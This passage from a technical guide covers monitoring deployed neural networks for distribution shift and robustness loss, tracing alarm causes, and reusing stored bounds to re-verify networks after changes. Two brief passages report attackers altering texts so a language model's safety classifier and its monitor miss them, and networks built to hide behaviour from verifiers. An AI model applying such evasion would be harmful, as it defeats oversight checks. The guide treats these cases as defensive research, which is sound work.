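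Those experiments compared D3M with Detectron, an older method that needs the training data and trains extra models during operation. The table shows how often each detected a shift known to reduce accuracy, at a false alarm level of 10%.

| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
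| Photographs, new collection | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue images, another hospital | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M's results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 33 points on the heart disease records with 50 inputs. The most encouraging result comes from a network that used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy barely changed over several years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers instead added patients older than those in the training data, accuracy clearly fell and D3M detected the shift.

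The false alarm level applies to each batch, so false alarms accumulate with repeated testing here too. At 10% per batch, weekly checks on an unchanged network have a 99.6% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A team can instead bet on the alarms, multiplying the wealth by 5.5 after an alarm and by 0.5 after a quiet batch. The average multiplier is 1 if unchanged data cause alarms 10% of the time. At the 74% detection rate for photographs, the wealth would reach 20 after three or four batches on average.

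### When the loss is "not robust at ε"

Both methods track general performance. To track robustness, the team sets the loss to 1 if an input is not locally robust at ε and to 0 if it is. A verifier can calculate this loss for any input without the correct label. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works without modification, and verification time becomes the scarce resource.

Any robust fraction has to be measured with the same verifier or attack, and the same time limit, as the baseline. Tracking robust accuracy instead would still require labels.

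To apply prediction-powered monitoring to robustness, a team uses the verifier's result as the true label and a fast estimate of the radius as the synthetic label. Suppose 20% of inputs are now non-robust and the alarm threshold is 11%. For each input it verifies, the team runs the fast estimate on 15 others. The fast estimate flags 85% of non-robust inputs and about 4% of robust ones. With η at 0.76, combining the two sources gives an estimate whose variance is 62% lower than that from verified inputs alone.

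The delay falls much less, because the test has to allow for a combined estimate that can range from −η to 1 + η instead of 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula gives a delay of about 177 verified inputs instead of 198, with the best setting for each method. A plain wealth test with r at 11% and the same 2.5% error rate takes about 108. This test checks whether the non-robust rate stays at or below 11% at every input, whereas the other two check the average so far. The wealth test is therefore the better starting point for yes-or-no robustness results.

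D3M is harder to adapt to robustness. In the earlier example of ageing sensors, the robust fraction fell from 1 to 0.5 while accuracy stayed at 100%. Three similar classifiers, with scores of 1.9a − b, 2a − b and 2.1a − b, agree on all four inputs both before and after the change, so their disagreement stays at zero. D3M also draws each answer at random from the class probabilities, so it may react when inputs move closer to a border. But those probabilities measure confidence, and doubling every class score would reduce this disagreement without changing any robustness radius. A D3M alarm therefore gives an owner a reason to verify a sample, but the absence of an alarm is no evidence about robustness.

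### A monitor that trusted the classifier's scores

Leong's study includes a case in which the monitor failed. It concerns *safety classifiers*, which score the text sent to a language model as safe or unsafe. The monitor compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference set and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much.

In 86.8% of 800 runs with artificial shifts, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and none on a matching unchanged stream. This was a fairly easy test, because the reference texts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. The monitor was also sensitive to the choice of reference data. Its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on harmless text from a wider range of sources, then fell to 2.6% after recalibration on representative text.

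Leong then tested the monitors on 22 harmful texts that an attacker had altered so that one classifier scored them as safe. That classifier's monitor raised an alarm in only 2 of 40 runs, because most of the texts' scores looked like those of ordinary safe text. A second classifier, which the attacker had not targeted, scored most of the texts as unsafe, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All the runs reused the same 22 texts, so these counts are not reliable detection rates. The second monitor's 26 misses suggest that 22 texts were too few to detect easily, even when their scores looked unusual.

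Any monitor that uses only a classifier's scores can miss an attack, because an attack that changes the answer can also make the score look normal. A robustness check also examines nearby inputs, so it may expose an altered text whose safe rating does not hold for those inputs. But a test of the average robust fraction would probably still miss an attack that alters only a few texts, because a random sample of a busy service's traffic is unlikely to include any of them.

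## Finding the cause of an alarm and choosing a response

The tests in the previous section can show that robustness has fallen, but the right response depends on the cause.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Fault in the monitor | It raises alarms on stored results that have not changed |
| Changed network or software | Stored inputs now give different results |
| Broken sensor or data pipeline | The change begins at one device or one processing step |
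| Changed population | Familiar inputs arrive in new proportions, and each group is as robust as before |
| New conditions outside the domain | Inputs break the recorded limits although the sensors pass their checks |
| Deliberate attack | Fragile inputs come from a few senders, or a second, independent model disagrees about them |

### Rerunning stored data

A team can eliminate half of these causes by rerunning data whose results it already knows:

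1. Feed the baseline's stored robustness results into the statistical test. Repeated alarms here point to the monitor.
2. Run the stored reference inputs through the current network, with the original verifier and time limit. Different results point to the network, its software or the verifier.
3. Run stored raw recordings through the whole system. If step 2 matched the baseline and this step does not, the fault lies in the processing between the sensor and the network.

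If all three match, the live inputs themselves have changed.

Step 2 has to run on the machine in service, because the same network file can behave differently on different machines. Common file formats leave out number types and numerical optimisations (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025). For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use such differences to switch on hidden behaviour in only one environment, and every verifier they tested missed it. They designed those networks to deceive, and Murray's tests showed that rounding matters much less in ordinary 32-bit networks.

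### Sensor, population or attacker

Comparing devices is a good way to tell a faulty sensor from a change in the environment. If results worsen for one camera of four but hold steady for the others, which are watching similar scenes, the camera is the likely cause. Sensor faults can seriously reduce performance. In tests for *VALISENS* (2025), a driving system with several sensors, an object detector's score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened.

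Device records also help identify the cause of an alarm. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that checks for a covered lens by comparing each frame's brightness and fine texture with those of recent clean frames. It uses the camera's day-night signal to ignore the normal switch at dusk, and it never adds a frame that raised an alarm to the clean set, so a lasting fault cannot become part of the reference. The monitor raised no false alarms in about nine hours of video, but it reacted to only 3 of 80 sequences in which the camera had moved, so the absence of an alarm does not rule out a camera fault.

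The team compares robust fractions within groups to identify a changed population, as in the earlier example of label shift. For alarms about accuracy, *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs one test on the inputs alone and another that also uses the correct labels. If only the second test raises an alarm, the correct answers have probably changed, as when a new infection becomes severe in children. Such a concept shift cannot by itself cause a robustness alarm.

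Attacks are the hardest cause to establish. In Leong's tests, an attacker altered 49 texts to get past one safety classifier, and a second classifier that the attacker had not targeted flagged 37 of them. The second classifier would probably flag fewer if the attacker targeted both. An alarm from a system built to catch attackers also does not prove that there was an attack. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) found that changes in genuine recordings caused alerts as well.

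In a large organisation, the first problem may be finding the team responsible. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose tracing a shift first to a subsystem, then to a component, and only then to the outside world. One of their examples has a cause that is easy to overlook, a decision by the company itself. When the company changes which customers it contacts, the network that picks their special offers suddenly receives data on a different population.

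### Testing a suspected cause on old data

A data fault and a population change can look the same. Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a *join*, the step that matches listening records to users, may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) simulated both cases and estimated the network's current F1 score, which balances missed detections against false alarms. The table shows the average error of three estimates.

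| What changed | Assuming no change | Assuming a changed population | Assuming a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The wrong assumption was worse than ignoring the shift, and when both changes occurred, each single explanation was worse too.

The method therefore reproduces both changes on older data with known labels. The program reads the fault from system records, such as the share of failed joins, and damages the old data in the same way. It then gives more weight to the kinds of user who have become more common, using only columns that the fault did not affect. The network's score on the resulting data estimates its current performance. The program then scores the network again without the fault, and the difference between the two scores estimates the gain from repair.

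For example, suppose the old data were half yearly and half monthly subscribers, and 80% are now monthly.

| | Yearly | Monthly | Old mix | Current mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the fault | 90% | 80% | 85% | 82% |
| Accuracy with the fault | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 65% |

Current accuracy is an estimated 65%, and repair would add 17 points. A test on the old mix would show a gain of only 12.5 points.

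Leest and colleagues injected six types of fault into real data from twelve benchmark datasets and three cases that ran over time. With missing data in the subscriber case, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points when they assumed no change, 4.9 when they allowed only for population change, and 3.0 when they allowed for both changes. The combined method was usually the best. Allowing for population change improved the estimated repair gain in every comparison, but sometimes only slightly. On the twelve datasets with missing data, for example, it reduced the error in F1 from 0.75 to 0.68 points.

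A twelve-week simulation of the subscriber case shows how the results could guide repairs. In week 6, many joins were failing, but fixing them would have helped little. A wrong payment table mattered more. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

The method depends on correctly identifying the fault and having the records to reproduce it. The old data must include the kinds of input that now occur, so the method cannot assess conditions that are new to the domain. The relation between the true inputs and the outcomes must also be unchanged within each group used for weighting. The tests used only artificial faults and tabular data, so the method's value for real incidents or images is still unknown.

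Because a verifier can measure robustness directly on live inputs, only the repair estimate is useful. It is still needed because nobody can verify the inputs a broken sensor would have recorded if it had been working.

### Handing over, restricting, repairing or retraining

Handing over control is usually the fastest response. In the *Simplex architecture*, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies to deep learning, a monitor switches from a high-performance controller to a simple, safe one. The safe controller may simply stop the machine, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it need not offer the same functions as the high-performance one. The system loses service while the safe controller runs, so the design also needs a rule for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex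 Architecture* (2025) switches back only after the system is safe and stable.

There may not be enough time to hand control to a person. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the US road safety regulator is examining nine crashes in which Tesla's driving system did not recognise poor visibility until it was too late. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. According to further analysis, an update to the visibility monitor would have affected only three of the nine. A handover plan therefore needs a measurement of how much warning the person will get, as well as someone to take over.

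Restricting the domain, for instance to daylight, keeps the existing proofs valid for the remaining inputs. This works only if the system can reliably detect inputs outside the new limits.

Repairing the data often takes little effort, but it can do harm if the owner has already retrained the network on the faulty data. The network is then fitted to the fault, and removing the fault creates another shift.

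Retraining suits lasting changes. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes over a stated period. If retraining and verification cost €20,000 and would prevent €500 of mistakes a week, they pay for themselves after 40 weeks. An owner who plans to replace the system in 30 weeks should choose another response.

### Networks that adapt while they run

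*Test-time adaptation* changes a network during use, generally without labels. Many networks rescale their internal values using averages from training, and a common method replaces these with averages from the current batch of inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues report in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) that this raised accuracy on corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10 from 57.5% to 78.0%.

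The same study shows how easily adaptation can fail. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a version of this method worked well when the classes arrived mixed together. When images of the same class arrived together, its accuracy was 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged network. Zhang and colleagues therefore label a few inputs and use them to decide whether to adapt on each batch. This reached 51.28%, only slightly above the unchanged network, so the benefit here came almost entirely from avoiding harmful adaptation.

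Adapting the network invalidates the baseline, as any other change to it would. When the network uses batch averages, its output for an image also depends on the other images in the batch, so even a statement of local robustness has to specify the batch.

The monitor can also fail. Some methods train the network to be more confident, which lowers its measured uncertainty whether or not its answers are right, so a fixed alarm threshold on uncertainty stops working. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* recalculates the threshold after each update, using the same 1,000 stored labelled examples. When the researchers deliberately made a network *collapse*, so that it gave every input the same answer, this monitor soon raised an alarm.

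Adaptation can also hide a lasting change. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) added lasting changes to data for forecasting models. A detector monitoring the original model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. It raised none when monitoring the adapted model's errors, because the model had adapted to the change. With realistic delays in feedback, the adapted model also did worse than the original in 29 of 30 comparisons, so adaptation did not make up for the missing alarms with better forecasts.

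The same study found that overlapping data was one cause of false alarms. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 correct values. In simulations without change, this overlap raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

Automatic responses can make the damage worse. When feedback was immediate, Han and colleagues' full system became unstable in 60 of 450 runs. Removing a step that reset part of the adapter's internal state cut this to 1. With delayed feedback, the counts were 2 with the reset and 3 without it, which is no clear difference. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that resetting image classifiers helped even when they had not collapsed. The two resets work differently, so owners have to test the one they choose on their own system.

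Without labels, a run of identical answers could mean either that the network has collapsed or that the inputs are alike. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reclassifying a stored bank of inputs and measuring the largest share that receives any single answer. Deliberate attacks are another danger. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) warns that one altered input can cause a wrong answer and also push later updates in a harmful direction.

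An owner who still wants adaptation should run an unchanged copy of the model alongside the adapted one and monitor both. The team also has to test the adapted version regularly on the stored reference inputs and save earlier versions so that it can restore them if needed.

### Which responses need re-verification

| Response | New verification of the network |
|---|---|
| Correct the monitor | No, but test the monitor again |
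| Hand over to a person or safe controller | No, but the fallback needs its own checks |
| Restrict the domain | No, if the new domain lies inside the verified one |
| Repair a sensor or data pipeline | No, if inputs return to their earlier state; a different model of sensor needs a fresh check |
| Return to the previous network and software | No, if they match the baseline exactly |
| Extend the domain | Yes, for the added region |
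| Retrain or compress | Yes, for the whole domain |
| Adapt in use | Yes, after every update, which is rarely practical |

Even where no new proof is necessary, the team should measure the robust fraction again to confirm that the response worked.

### A camera that fails at night

Suppose four cameras at a depot use the same network to decide whether a person is standing in the vehicle lane. Each week the team verifies 150 day images and 150 night images from each camera. At camera 3, the robust fraction is still 0.92 by day but has fallen from 0.88 to 0.70 at night, below the threshold of 0.82. The fall is almost seven standard errors.

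The team first checks the 45 night images that failed. The verifier found counterexamples for 41 and timed out on only 4, so a slower verifier did not cause the alarm. The stored night images give the same results as before on camera 3's own hardware, which rules out the network and its software as the cause. The values for the other three cameras are still close to 0.88, so a change across the whole site is unlikely. Nothing suggests tampering with the images.

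On a single evening, the average brightness of camera 3's night images dropped from 70 to 45 on a scale of 0 to 255. The camera's infrared filter still switches at dusk, and dirt on the lens would probably affect daytime images too, so the team suspects the infrared lamp. Ma and colleagues' monitor would have missed this fault at the settings they tested, because its check for a covered lens requires an average brightness of at least 60 and its check for sudden changes requires a jump of more than 80.

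It has also rained more than usual. To separate the two effects, the team darkens the stored night images, adds the extra noise that dim images have, and gives rainy nights more weight.

| Robust fraction at night | Usual weather | Current weather |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp working | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Lamp dim | 0.73 | 0.70 |

A dim lamp and more rain together reproduce the measured robust fraction of 0.70. Repairing the lamp should bring the fraction back to about 0.86, which is above the threshold.

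Until the lamp is repaired, a guard checks the lane at night and the network handles only daytime images from camera 3. Retraining on dim images would take longer, require new proofs and leave the lamp broken. Adaptation would be even riskier, because the lane is empty for most of the night and nearly every batch would contain only one class.

A technician finds that half of the lamp's diodes have failed and replaces the lamp with one of the same model. On the following nights, 131 of 150 images (0.87) are robust, and the network resumes night work without re-verification.

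The decision would be different if the depot had permanently dimmed its lights and all four cameras had deteriorated. The owner could use the network only in daytime or install more lamps, and the existing proofs would still hold. Retraining it for the darker site would mean verifying it again.

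## Re-verification with stored bounds

A team that extends the input domain or retrains the network needs a new proof, but can often reuse parts of the old one. Many verifiers calculate a range of values for every neuron, layer by layer. If the team stores these ranges, the new proof only has to show that the neurons' values stay within them for the new inputs or weights.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, define the task this way with self-driving cars in mind. Engineers keep finding unanticipated inputs and fine-tuning the network in response, and fully verifying it again after every change could take too long.

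### Two problems and what to store for them

The property to prove is that the network maps every input in a domain D_in to an output in a safe set D_out. Local robustness is the special case in which D_in contains every perturbation of one input up to ε, and D_out contains the outputs in which the original class has the highest score. A proof that the network predicts the same class throughout a larger box also establishes local robustness at every input in the box that is at least ε from its boundary.

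Cheng and Yan pose two problems, both starting from a network that someone has already proved safe on D_in:

- *Safety verification under domain change*: the network stays the same, but a monitor has found inputs outside D_in. Is the network also safe on the enlarged domain?
- *Safety verification between two versions*: fine-tuning has slightly changed the weights, and the domain may have grown too. Is the new network safe?

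The main records to keep are the state abstractions S₁ to Sₙ, one for each layer. The first layer maps every input in D_in into S₁, the second maps every point in S₁ into S₂, and so on up to Sₙ, which lies inside D_out. A team can also store a Lipschitz constant or a *network abstraction*, a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original.

Storage is rarely an obstacle. For a network with 10,000 neurons, storing a lower and an upper bound per neuron takes about 80 kB per reference image at four bytes per bound, so the bounds for 2,000 images would fit in about 160 MB.

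### When the domain widens

Cheng and Yan's first example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four neurons:

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)
n₂ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂)
n₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
n₄ = max(0, 2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃)

Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron using only the ranges of the values that feed into it. With both inputs between −1 and 1, n₁ and n₂ can each reach 3 and n₃ can be as low as 0, so the upper bound on n₄ is 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12. The original proof stored the range from 0 to 12 and showed that the layers after n₄ are safe for every value in it.

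Now both inputs may go up to 1.1.

| | Inputs from −1 to 1 | Inputs from −1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of n₁ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3.1 |
| Range of n₂ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3.1 |
| Range of n₃ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.1 |
| Upper bound on n₄ by interval arithmetic | 12 | 12.4 |
| True maximum of n₄ | 6 | 6.2 |

The new bound of 12.4 is outside the stored range, so the old proof no longer applies directly. But no input can produce 12.4, because n₁ and n₂ cannot both reach 3.1. n₁ reaches it only at x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = −1, and n₂ only at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.1. An exact solver accounts for such conflicts by encoding these two layers as a mixed-integer program and checking whether any input in the wider domain brings n₄ to 12. None does, because the true maximum is 6.2, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.1. Since 6.2 is inside the stored range, the old proof covers everything after n₄, and the network is safe on the wider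 domain.

The general condition is that the first two layers map every input in the enlarged domain into S₂. Cheng and Yan use two layers rather than one because layer-by-layer bounds tend to become loose after two nonlinear layers, so an exact solver can improve on them. If the condition fails, the team can calculate new ranges for the early layers and check, one layer at a time, whether the values are back within a stored set. If they are, the old proof covers the remaining layers.

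The check passes in this example only because the stored bound was loose. If the team had stored the exact maximum of 6, the new maximum of 6.2 would have failed. The tightest ranges are therefore the worst to store, so a team that expects changes should widen them as far as the later layers allow.

Some by-products of a proof cannot be reused when the domain grows. Exact solvers add *cuts*, extra conditions that rule out impossible solutions, and Cheng and Yan observed that these become invalid in a larger domain. Elsaleh and colleagues store *conflicts*, combinations of neuron states that a verifier has ruled out. These remain valid only if the new inputs are a subset of the old ones and the network has not changed, so they help in a search for the robustness radius that moves from large ε to small, but not when the domain has to grow.

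### Reusing a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant can extend a proof to new inputs without reanalyzing the layers. If ℓ is the constant and κ is the largest distance from a new input to the nearest old one, every new output is within ℓκ of the old output range.

In Cheng and Yan's second example, both inputs originally lie between 1 and 2, and the wider domain lets each range from 0.99 to 2.01. The farthest new inputs are at the corners, √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014 from the old domain, which they round up to 0.02. The constant is 100, so an output can move by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. The old output range of [1, 8] therefore becomes [−1, 10], which is within the permitted range of [−10, 10], so the network is still safe.

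The wider output range only just fits. Without the rounding, the domain could have grown by about 0.014 on each side before the upper end of the output range passed 10. Extending a domain of 1 to 2 by 0.02 on each side is therefore already too much for this method, although the network may be safe there. With a constant of 10 instead of 100, the domain could have grown ten times as far, so the method's usefulness depends largely on how small the constant is.

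Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every network. The simplest substitute is the product of the individual layers' constants, but this bound is very loose. For example, when the small classifier from earlier sections computes its score, 2a − b, in two steps, each step has a constant of 2 in the maximum norm. The product is therefore 4, while the true constant is 3.

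Xu and Sivaranjani calculate a *local* constant, one that applies only within a stated region. Inside a small region many neurons are always on or always off, so the network's output can't change as fast as it might elsewhere. Their method works for the Euclidean norm, and its computing time grows only linearly with the number of layers. For very small regions, the bound came close to the network's actual steepness at the region's centre.

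A local constant suits re-verification if its region includes the new inputs as well as the old ones. A constant calculated only for the original domain no longer suffices when the domain grows, so it is better to start with a somewhat larger region and accept a slightly higher constant.

### When the weights change

After fine-tuning, the old ranges describe a network that is no longer in service. They may still be valid for the new one, and Cheng and Yan give conditions for checking this layer by layer:

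1. Every input in the domain lands in S₁ after the new first layer.
2. Every point in each stored set lands in the next stored set after the new layer between them.
3. Every point in the last stored set before the output leads to a safe output.

If all the checks succeed, they form a complete proof for the new network. Each check involves a single layer and doesn't depend on the others, so they can all run at once. The same conditions also work when the domain has grown and the weights have changed.

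The two-layer form of the small classifier computes p = a + b and q = a − b, then the score 0.5p + 1.5q. In its verified box, a runs from 0.4 to 1 and b from 0 to 0.4. After proving that the answer is "class one" throughout the box, the team could have stored either the exact ranges of p and q or ranges with a margin of 0.05.

| Stored ranges | p | q | Lowest score they allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
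| With a margin | 0.35 to 1.45 | −0.05 to 1.05 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning changes the second neuron to q = a − 1.05b and the score to 0.5p + 1.6q. The new q runs from −0.02 to 1, which extends outside the exact range, so the first-layer check fails with that range. The new q does fit within the range with a margin, and the lowest score the ranges with margins allow is 0.5 × 0.35 − 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.095. Because this is positive, the team has a proof for the new network.

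Checking one layer at a time can be too crude for a real network, because each check has to cover every point in a stored set, including combinations of values that no input produces. Cheng and Yan therefore also let a team skip some stored sets. For a network with six layers, the team could reuse only S₂ and S₄ and run three checks of two layers each. These checks take longer, but the new network doesn't have to stay within every old range.

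Re-verification can also reuse a stored network abstraction, a simpler network whose outputs include all those of the original. If a check shows that they also include all those of the fine-tuned network, the old proof about the abstraction covers the fine-tuned network too.

For robustness, these methods help most with the baseline's reference images, which a team has to verify again after every update. A new image from operation has no stored ranges of its own.

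### What a failed check means

All these conditions are *sufficient* but not necessary, so a failed check doesn't disprove the property. With the exact ranges in the example above, the check failed because q fell to −0.02, even though the new classifier's score stays above zero throughout the box, with a minimum of 0.37.

That check failed on a real input whose effect the next layer would have absorbed. A check can also fail on a point in a stored set that no input ever produces. In either case the network is safe, but the proof no longer holds. The Lipschitz condition can also fail when the classifier is robust. If the verified box is widened so that b can reach 0.45, the Lipschitz constant of 3 guarantees only a score of at least 0.4 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.25, less than the 0.3 needed for robustness at ε = 0.1. The true lowest score is 0.35, so the classifier is robust throughout the wider box.

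Showing that a network is unsafe requires finding an input in the domain that leads to a forbidden output. Until then, the correct result to record for a failed check is "unknown", as for a timeout. A team that counts failed checks as lost robustness will report a decline after almost every update.

When one stored set fails, Cheng and Yan's method replaces it with a larger set that contains the new values, then carries this set forward through the next layers. If the values fall back inside a stored set at a later layer, the property holds. If they never do, a verifier has to check whether the new network can reach the extra part of the enlarged set, which is a smaller problem because it involves only a sub-network. In the worst case, the failure is in the first layer, nothing can be reused, and the team has to verify the whole network again.

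### The test on a model vehicle

Cheng and Yan tested their conditions on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that uses a camera to follow a track. Its network takes a 224 by 224 pixel image and returns one number, which determines the point the vehicle should steer towards.

The researchers verified only the layers after the convolutional ones, which extract visual features, because the tools of the time could not handle the whole network. The domain was a box around the feature values of the training images, plus a buffer. The vehicle then drove around the track, and whenever a feature value fell outside its range, the researchers widened the domain to include it. They also fine-tuned the network several times, leaving the convolution weights fixed so that the features kept their meaning.

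The table gives the time for re-verification as a share of the time for the original verification.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider domain | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Changed weights | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

The best result, 0.16%, is a speed-up of about 600 times, while the worst, 37.52%, is a speed-up of less than three times. Cheng and Yan explain that the first network was already quick to verify, so there was less time to save.

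Re-verification took longer with changed weights in every case, and the true gap is probably wider. The researchers split the network into two parts and counted only the time for the slower one, assuming that both run in parallel. On a single processor, the total could be up to twice as high, or as much as 75% in the first case.

These results are encouraging for a first attempt that takes little computation, but they come from one small network on one track. Every property held, so the table doesn't show how much more work is needed when a check fails and the team has to repair the ranges. The experiment also tested only stored ranges, not Lipschitz constants or network abstractions. Because the domain consists of feature values, retraining the convolutions would make the stored ranges meaningless.

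### Re-verifying while the system runs

In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, Wei and Liu (2021) combine three techniques, aiming to repeat the proof during operation whenever the inputs or weights shift.

The first, *branch management*, keeps the way an earlier proof divided the input set. Suppose a verifier could not prove a property for all inputs from 0 to 1 at once and kept halving the range until it had eight pieces, each with its own proof. If the inputs now range from 0.1 to 1.1 and the network is the same, only those from 1 to 1.1 need a new proof. If the weights have changed, the verifier has to check all eight pieces again, but it can skip the checks on the whole range, the halves and the quarters, which failed before. That is 7 of 15 checks, so reusing the pieces after an update saves at most about half the work.

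*Perturbation tolerance analysis* can save much more, because it determines in advance how much change the existing proof allows. To allow for changes in the inputs, a verifier can prove the property on a slightly larger set than necessary, so that small shifts need no new proof. It can also calculate how far the inputs may move by dividing the distance between the output range and the safety limit by the Lipschitz constant. In Cheng and Yan's example this gives 2/100, so inputs may move by up to 0.02.

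For weights, Wei and Liu replace each weight with an interval and prove the property for every network whose weights lie inside. If the small classifier must be robust at ε = 0.1 throughout the verified box, the most damaging perturbed input is (0.3, 0.5), where the score is 0.1. If the weights 2 and −1 may each move by δ, the lowest score there is 0.1 − 0.8δ, which stays positive as long as δ is less than 0.125. An update to 1.9a − 1.1b is therefore safe without further proof, once each new weight is checked against its interval. The crudely quantized version from an earlier section, 1.8a − 1.2b, is outside the intervals and in this case has lost robustness, since its score at (0.3, 0.5) is −0.06.

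*Incremental computation* recalculates only what a change affects. If fine-tuning has changed only the last layer, the stored ranges for all earlier layers are still correct, and the verifier can start from the last of these. If the first layer has changed, the method saves no work, because every later range depends on that layer.

### Training the new network to fit the old proof

In the methods described so far, the team updates the network first and then checks whether the old ranges still hold. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) instead use the stored ranges to guide the retraining. They attach a *certificate* to each verified property, with a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. An outsider can validate the certificate one layer at a time without repeating the verification.

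During retraining, the program adds a few examples from each certificate's input region and penalises weight changes that would break the bounds. After each round of training, it checks the certificates. If a certificate has broken, the program relaxes the bounds locally if the later layers allow this, and otherwise adjusts the weights until the bounds hold again.

Pham and Sun kept all the verified properties on four datasets, including images and aircraft collision avoidance, where ordinary retraining often lost them. The networks were small, though. One digit classifier had three hidden layers of 10 neurons and was originally trained only on the digits 0 and 1. Its certificates covered 25 images at ε = 0.01. Pham and Sun then added neurons and trained it to recognize 2 and 3. In one certificate for an image of a 1, the score for "1" is at least 2.58 and the score for "0" is at most −3.45,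 which leaves a lot of room for change. But the old certificate has no bounds for the new classes, so an owner who adds classes has to prove separately that none of them can score higher than the original answer.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of weight intervals. Its program searches for the largest region of weights in which every network meets a required average performance. The owner can then update the network with any training method, and the program moves any weight outside the region to the nearest edge. If a weight's interval is 1.9 to 2.1, for example, a proposed value of 2.3 becomes 2.1. The updated network needs no new proof, whatever data the owner used to train it. This would suit a regulator that approves changes in advance, as the FDA does.

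The guarantee is weaker than a set of robustness proofs. It covers an average, which is accuracy in these experiments, so the network can still get worse on individual inputs. The average is also measured on a sample, so the guarantee must allow for sampling error. With 2,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality sets this margin at 2.7 percentage points, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 15% requires proving a rate of at most 12.3% on the sample. An owner could in principle use the robust fraction instead of accuracy, but the program would then have to bound the combined effects of changed weights and perturbed inputs, and the bounds would be looser.

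Loose bounds are the main difficulty. Uncertainty in an early layer grows as it passes through later layers, so in a deep network the early weights may be allowed to change very little. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also found that the largest region was not the most useful. As the search continued, the region grew mainly by allowing more change in weights that had little effect on the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task could still barely change. They therefore save several regions during the search and choose among them when the update arrives.

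### Bounding the difference between two networks

Fine-tuning and pruning usually leave the new network close to the old one, but separate score ranges for each network can hide this. If a score lies between 1 and 8 in the old network and between 1 and 8.1 in the new one, the ranges allow a difference of up to 7.1 at the same input, even though the real difference may never exceed 0.1.

*Differential verification* tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer, alongside the networks themselves. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) used it to prove that no output changes by more than a set amount. Their median speed-up was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, the median speed-up over the general verifier α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold.

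A stored robustness proof for the old network, combined with a bound on how much the scores have changed, can prove that the new network is robust. If the old network's winning class led by at least 0.5 everywhere within ε of an input, and no score has changed by more than 0.1 in that region, the lead is still at least 0.3 and the new network is robust there.

Without a stored lead, the method is much less useful. Teuber and colleagues found that it did not help them prove directly that two networks always choose the same class, and they argue that this is a limit of differential verification in general. Near a border between classes, even a tiny difference in scores can change the answer. They instead require agreement only where the old network is confident. The method's advantage also shrinks as the networks' weights move further apart, so it suits a light pruning better than a long retraining.

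### When reuse costs more than it saves

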